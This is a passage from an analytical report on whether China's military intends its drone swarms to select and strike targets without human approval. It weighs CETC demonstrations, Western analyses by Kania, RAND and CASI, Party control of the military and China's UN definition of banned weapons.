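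Developers are now trying to connect craft of all these types. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, reports that a state aerospace company will show a new version of its Hongshan control system at Zhuhai from 7 to 13 December. The 2024 version coordinated drone swarms. The upgrade can also link ground vehicles and unmanned boats, and it supports operations against enemy unmanned craft.

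### Why working without a signal matters

A swarm's radio link matters more to the dispute than the number of aircraft, because it carries both the operator's approval and any order to call off an attack. Under the PLA researchers' definition of a human on the loop, a swarm that has lost its link is not allowed to attack.

CETC's engineers seem to contradict that rule. In a 2026 state television video about the 96-drone swarm, quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, they say that the drones can still complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "without human controls". If the mission included a strike, nobody could approve or stop it as it happened. CCTV's military channel describes Atlas very differently, comparing the operator to someone holding nearly a hundred kites on one string.

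"Zero signal" could refer to the link with the operator, to satellite navigation or to the links between drones. A swarm that loses only its operator link can still coordinate. If the drones also lose contact with each other, they have to track their neighbours with cameras or follow a prearranged plan, and saying that they operate "together" becomes a much stronger claim. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that CETC's own research institute concedes that swarms mixing different types of craft still have trouble in such conditions.

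A drone strike in complete radio silence may still hit a target that a person chose. Suppose an operator marks a parked radar truck at 10:00, jamming starts at 10:02 and a drone hits the truck at 10:05. The drone had to find the truck again without help, but the operator selected it. If the operator had instead ordered the swarm to destroy any radar truck in a valley, and jamming had started before a drone detected one, the software would have selected the target. As with the landing ships, film of the attack would not show whether the operator or the software chose the truck.

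The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that similar claims by civilian firms make CETC's somewhat more credible. One small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" for small attack quadcopters. Such products make it more plausible that a drone could finish an attack after losing contact, but the same module would work in either of the two attacks on the radar truck, which differ in the orders the operator gave before the jamming began.

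People also disagree about whether to call the second attack autonomous. Philip Breedlove, a retired American general, told The Cipher Brief that there are no truly autonomous weapons, only weapons that people configure, train and launch into areas they have chosen, where the weapons kill targets they recognise by themselves. The drone that found its own truck in the valley fits this description. Breedlove would presumably not call it truly autonomous, but it would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive.

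## How analysts have read the demonstrations

Analysts disagree more about how the PLA intends to use the drones than about what the drones did. The films contain little evidence of those intentions, so both sides rely heavily on other material, such as PLA journals, research contracts and the Communist Party's usual approach to command.

### The case for intended autonomy

Soon after CETC announced its flight of 119 drones in 2017, Elsa Kania wrote in China Brief that China had made considerable progress in swarm intelligence. Kania expected future swarms to involve "semi- or fully autonomous systems" and thought the PLA might use them to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. Kania also drew on research guidelines issued in August 2016 by a department of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. The guidelines covered self-organising networks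 for "bee swarm" drones, resistance to jamming and software to identify targets.

A military that pays for both swarm networks and target recognition could combine them in one weapon. But the recognition software in the guidelines was for remote-sensing data, mostly images from satellites and aircraft, and an operator who picks targets on a screen would also want such software.

In *Battlefield Singularity*, published that November, Kania (2017) went further and suggested that the PLA could be less averse to taking people out of the loop if this brought an advantage. Some PLA thinkers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when human thought can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Kania also thought that legal and ethical worries would probably constrain the PLA less than the US military. But she noted that the PLA would probably worry about keeping control of autonomous weapons,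 and that its leaders did not necessarily agree with one another.

More recent PLA writings give this reading some support. Ditter cites specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences who wrote in 2024 that autonomous uncrewed platforms had become the preferred type of battlefield equipment, though they were not yet ready to replace most soldiers. NUDT authors predicted in 2020 that swarms would play "a pivotal role" in island landings, but admitted that Chinese swarm research was still at a theoretical stage. Wu Minwen, a senior colonel at NUDT, lists "algorithmization" as an advantage of swarms, by which Wu means handing large amounts of information to algorithms so that a swarm can do more than a human operator could.

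Ditter concludes from such sources that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms for a possible invasion or blockade of Taiwan. These sources are good evidence that the PLA wants swarms and has a use for them, but weaker evidence about who would decide to fire. Software can process information, as Wu wants, and still leave the choice of target to an officer.

In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) question how much control one person can have over dozens or hundreds of weapons. They cite a Chinese land-based system for shooting down incoming weapons that can track 32 targets but displays only eight. This suggests to them that its designers expected situations in which an operator could not control everything it did.

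The comparison with swarms is imperfect, because an operator has to approve targets rather than individual drones. If a commander sends six drones at each ship, 200 drones require only 33 decisions, and the operator could approve a whole flotilla at once. Speed also matters less in offence, as Morgan and colleagues observe in their discussion of American weapons, because the attacker chooses when and where to strike. It is therefore implausible that one operator with 200 drones would approve each drone's final dive, but the operator could still choose what the drones attack.

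*Machines in the Alleyways*, a CSET notice, summarises a recent article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan. The article makes the case most bluntly, describing the PLA's push for intelligentization as an attempt to delegate battlefield decisions to AI so that strikes need minimal human oversight. Cities give a military a motive to delegate because buildings block radio signals, but they are also full of civilians, so errors in target selection do more harm. The research shows that someone linked to the PLA takes the idea seriously, but the PLA could fund such work and still require human approval for strikes in the field.

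### The case for display

Kania also wrote in the 2017 article that the high-profile Chinese tests seemed to be deliberately following American ones with larger numbers of aircraft, which favours the opposite reading. Viewers can count aircraft in a film but cannot see who would authorise a strike, so a company that wants to impress them has good reason to add aircraft. However, a flight staged to beat a record can still teach engineers something they later use in a weapon.

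In the April 2020 Brookings paper, Kania put much more weight on what outsiders could not know. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon", and wrote that nobody could judge with high confidence how mature the technology was. Kania also warned that appearance does not reveal autonomy and that Chinese disclosures might be misdirection or disinformation. Such disclosures could exaggerate the PLA's capabilities or conceal them, and Kania thought the real capabilities very likely went well beyond what open sources reveal.

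In the 2020 paper, Kania still describes the PLA as actively pursuing autonomous capabilities and warns that it could rush unsafe or untested weapons into service. But Kania's view of what the public evidence supported had changed. After forecasting in 2017 where the PLA was heading, Kania focused in 2020 on what the evidence could show it had already done.

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including targeted strikes. Kania wrote in that paper that Esper probably meant a drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. If so, his warning was based at least partly on the company's own description of its product.

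CASI judged in an April 2025 report that PLA swarms probably still depended on central coordination, and it found no public evidence that any had reached full operational status. This assessment casts doubt on CETC's claims of decentralised control, at least for the swarms that military units have. It does not settle the dispute about intentions, because a PLA that planned to delegate strikes would also have to pass through this stage.

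CETC's own Intelligent Technology Research Institute has since described the limits of Chinese swarms. In an article that Liang reported in September 2026, it warned that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". The institute assessed swarms in five areas.

| Area | What CETC says Chinese swarms can do | What CETC says remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Groups of identical drones recover from losses, broken communications and interference | The same for mixed groups of air, land and sea craft |
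| Awareness | Drones pool their data to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
| Planning | Fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and divide up tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
| Missions | Swarms scout, strike and assess the damage | Working with ground and sea craft and across the armed services |
| Learning | Swarms improve through trial and error and simulated opposition | Learning entirely by themselves during operations |

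The third column is more credible than the second because a manufacturer gains from advertising its successes. But a list of unsolved problems is useful to an institute seeking research money, and this institute called for more research on coordination and jamming. It also complained of duplicated projects and an excessive focus on hype.

CETC claims abilities well beyond formation flying, including screening targets, striking them and assessing the damage, which together cover most of the kill chain. Liang doesn't describe how a strike is approved, so a swarm with every ability in the second column could still need an operator's permission to strike.

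### How far a formation flight should change an estimate

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the PLA intends to let swarms choose and strike targets without approval. The reader then sees a film of a formation flight. Such a flight would be 90% likely if the PLA had this intention and 80% likely if it did not, because a military that wanted only scouts, decoys or publicity would fly formations too. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

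(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33%

Now suppose the reader instead learns of an unscripted test in which drones, with all links to people cut, found and struck targets that nobody had picked for them. The PLA might well keep such a test secret, so the reader gives it a likelihood of only 30% even if the PLA intends to delegate, but 5% if it does not:

(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.125 = 72%

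The strike is much stronger evidence than the flight, even though it was less likely in either case. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 6 for the strike and only 1.125 for the flight. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach 40% after the strike alone.

The formation flights are not independent evidence, because the same few institutions made the films for much the same reasons. Ten independent flights would raise the estimate from 30% to 58%, but the tenth of these films adds almost nothing to the first nine. The absence of a public strike test is also weak evidence, since secrecy would explain it, and on these numbers it lowers the estimate from 30% to 24%. The Atlas film falls somewhere between the two cases, because it shows a strike, but CETC arranged the targets and an operator was involved.

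### RAND's "bounded autonomy"

Morgan and colleagues did the research for the RAND study between October 2017 and September 2018 and delivered the report in October 2018, but RAND did not release it until March 2020. They therefore could not consider CETC's truck-launched loitering munitions or anything later, and they warn in the preface that the report does not describe the state of the field at publication.

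Analysts found that China "seems to have avoided" building robotic weapons that identify targets, aim and fire without a person. The Sharp Claw II, a small armed ground vehicle, could find and track targets by itself but needed permission to engage them. A laser air-defence system called Low Altitude Guardian also needed permission to fire.

But simple software changes would let some of these weapons fire on their own, as is also true of some American weapons. Morgan and colleagues thought China's secret stealth drones might already be able to do so, and that the guns Chinese warships use to shoot down incoming missiles probably could. They also describe Sky Eye, an unarmed helicopter drone that identifies a target, marks it with a laser, checks whether it has been destroyed and moves on to the next. If another weapon automatically follows the laser, Sky Eye has in effect chosen what to hit.

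Their evidence on swarms is uneven. The passage on the PLA's swarming drones cites the Guangzhou light show of December 2017, a performance for a business conference. For the prediction that the PLA will launch swarms from aircraft against carriers and recover them in the air, they cite a mural that a RAND researcher photographed in a Beijing military museum. The PLA research projects they list are better evidence. One project concerned dense formations of small fixed-wing drones that avoid collisions, and another concerned dividing tasks among drones of different types. These projects show that the PLA itself wanted coordinated swarms, but none of the work on coordination required the software to choose a target.

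Morgan and colleagues expected even the PLA's most autonomous systems to have only "bounded autonomy", with close supervision by commanders and Party officials, and closer supervision still in politically sensitive operations. Morgan and colleagues did not specify whether a person would have to approve each strike. A swarm ordered to sink any landing ship in a given area, and nothing else, would have bounded autonomy but would still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive.

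### Party control as an argument for people and for machines

The PLA gives people little discretion, which is one reason to doubt that it will let machines choose targets. A Party committee in each unit oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Morgan and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the Party would hand decisions to computers that might produce answers contrary to its interests. They note that in 2017 the authorities quickly shut down two Chinese chatbots whose replies expressed no love for the Party.

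The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, regularly publishes articles saying that people will stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword and found that the number asserting the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The articles asserting human authority were equivalent to 4.7% of AI articles in 2018 and 6.1% in 2025, so the growth in AI coverage accounts for about two-thirds of their increase. Lim treats them as evidence of an institutional commitment and does not claim that they show what officers privately believe.

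The commitment is also open to interpretation. According to Lim, PLA Daily describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. This is closer to the usual English meaning of "on the loop" than to the PLA researchers' stricter one. The Week (2025) reports on another PLA Daily article, in which the preferred model was for humans to plan and AI to execute, with some human oversight. Execution could mean flying to a target that an officer chose, or finding one that fits the officer's plan.

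Party control can also favour machines, because software has no political views and does not disobey. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the PLA's reluctance to delegate might make it more willing to field highly autonomous systems, if senior commanders could control these more directly than they control junior soldiers. Lim similarly argues that the purges, which had removed five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, show Xi's distrust of commanders, and that AI is supposed to compensate for them. Lim's argument applies most directly to software that advises headquarters, and a general who relies on such software may still insist on approving every drone strike.

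Some PLA writers want the military to trust its frontline commanders more. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily has run at least four articles since 30 July on giving them more freedom. Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote in October that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, with major operations remaining under central command. In November two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute described how Ukrainian units using the Delta battlefield system can strike targets in their assigned area without asking again if they received the authority beforehand.

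These proposals would give officers more freedom, and if the PLA adopted them it would have less need to give machines the same freedom, because a nearby lieutenant could approve a swarm's targets without waiting for headquarters. But the Delta rule would be easy to write into software, since it consists of an area and a permission granted in advance. If the PLA became used to giving such permissions to units, it might find it easy to give them to swarms as well.

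Adoption is doubtful in any case. Wirth (2025) finds in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* that Xi's centralisation of power and insistence on Party discipline conflict with mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates choose the method. The PLA's doctrine prescribes mission command, but publishing the principle has not been enough to change its habits. Its promises about human control of AI may not be enough to change its practice either.

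Party control of the military could make China's leaders more or less willing to let swarms strike without human approval, depending on whether they fear disobedience or mistakes more. A swarm that follows Beijing's instructions after losing contact may seem safer than an officer who improvises, but one faulty rule could send every drone at the wrong ship and widen a war. Party control is therefore a good reason to expect senior commanders to write a swarm's rules, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether those rules will require a person to approve each strike.

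### China's definition of a banned weapon

In 2018 China proposed a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons at the United Nations, but it defined them so narrowly that it would have given up almost nothing. Morgan and colleagues concluded that the ban would probably not cover any current or planned Chinese or American weapon. It would not cover the American Aegis air-defence system even in its fully automatic mode, because the crew can switch it off. Nor would it cover a loitering munition that nobody could recall, unless the munition learned and changed its behaviour unpredictably. CETC, a leading Chinese developer of swarms, still listed fully independent learning during operations as unsolved in its 2026 assessment, so the proposal would have banned a feature that CETC had yet to achieve.

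Kania connects the proposal to "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain rivals while evading constraints oneself. Morgan and colleagues are less certain. They say China may genuinely fear the humanitarian or operational risks, or may want credit for supporting arms control while making it meaningless. The proposal covered only the use of such weapons, so China would remain free to develop them.

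A government that planned to field autonomous swarms would want a definition like this one, but so would a government that had not decided and wanted to keep its options open. Kania notes that other major powers are just as unwilling to restrict themselves. The definition is therefore weak evidence of intent, though it shows that China's support for a ban is not evidence of restraint. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules but did not decide whether these will be binding.

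A binding rule might have some effect. Morgan and colleagues point out that China stopped producing a laser designed to blind people permanently after it signed the treaty against such weapons, although it later developed lasers that reportedly blind only temporarily. Autonomy would be harder to police, because a single software setting may determine whether a swarm waits for approval, and no other government could easily check that setting.
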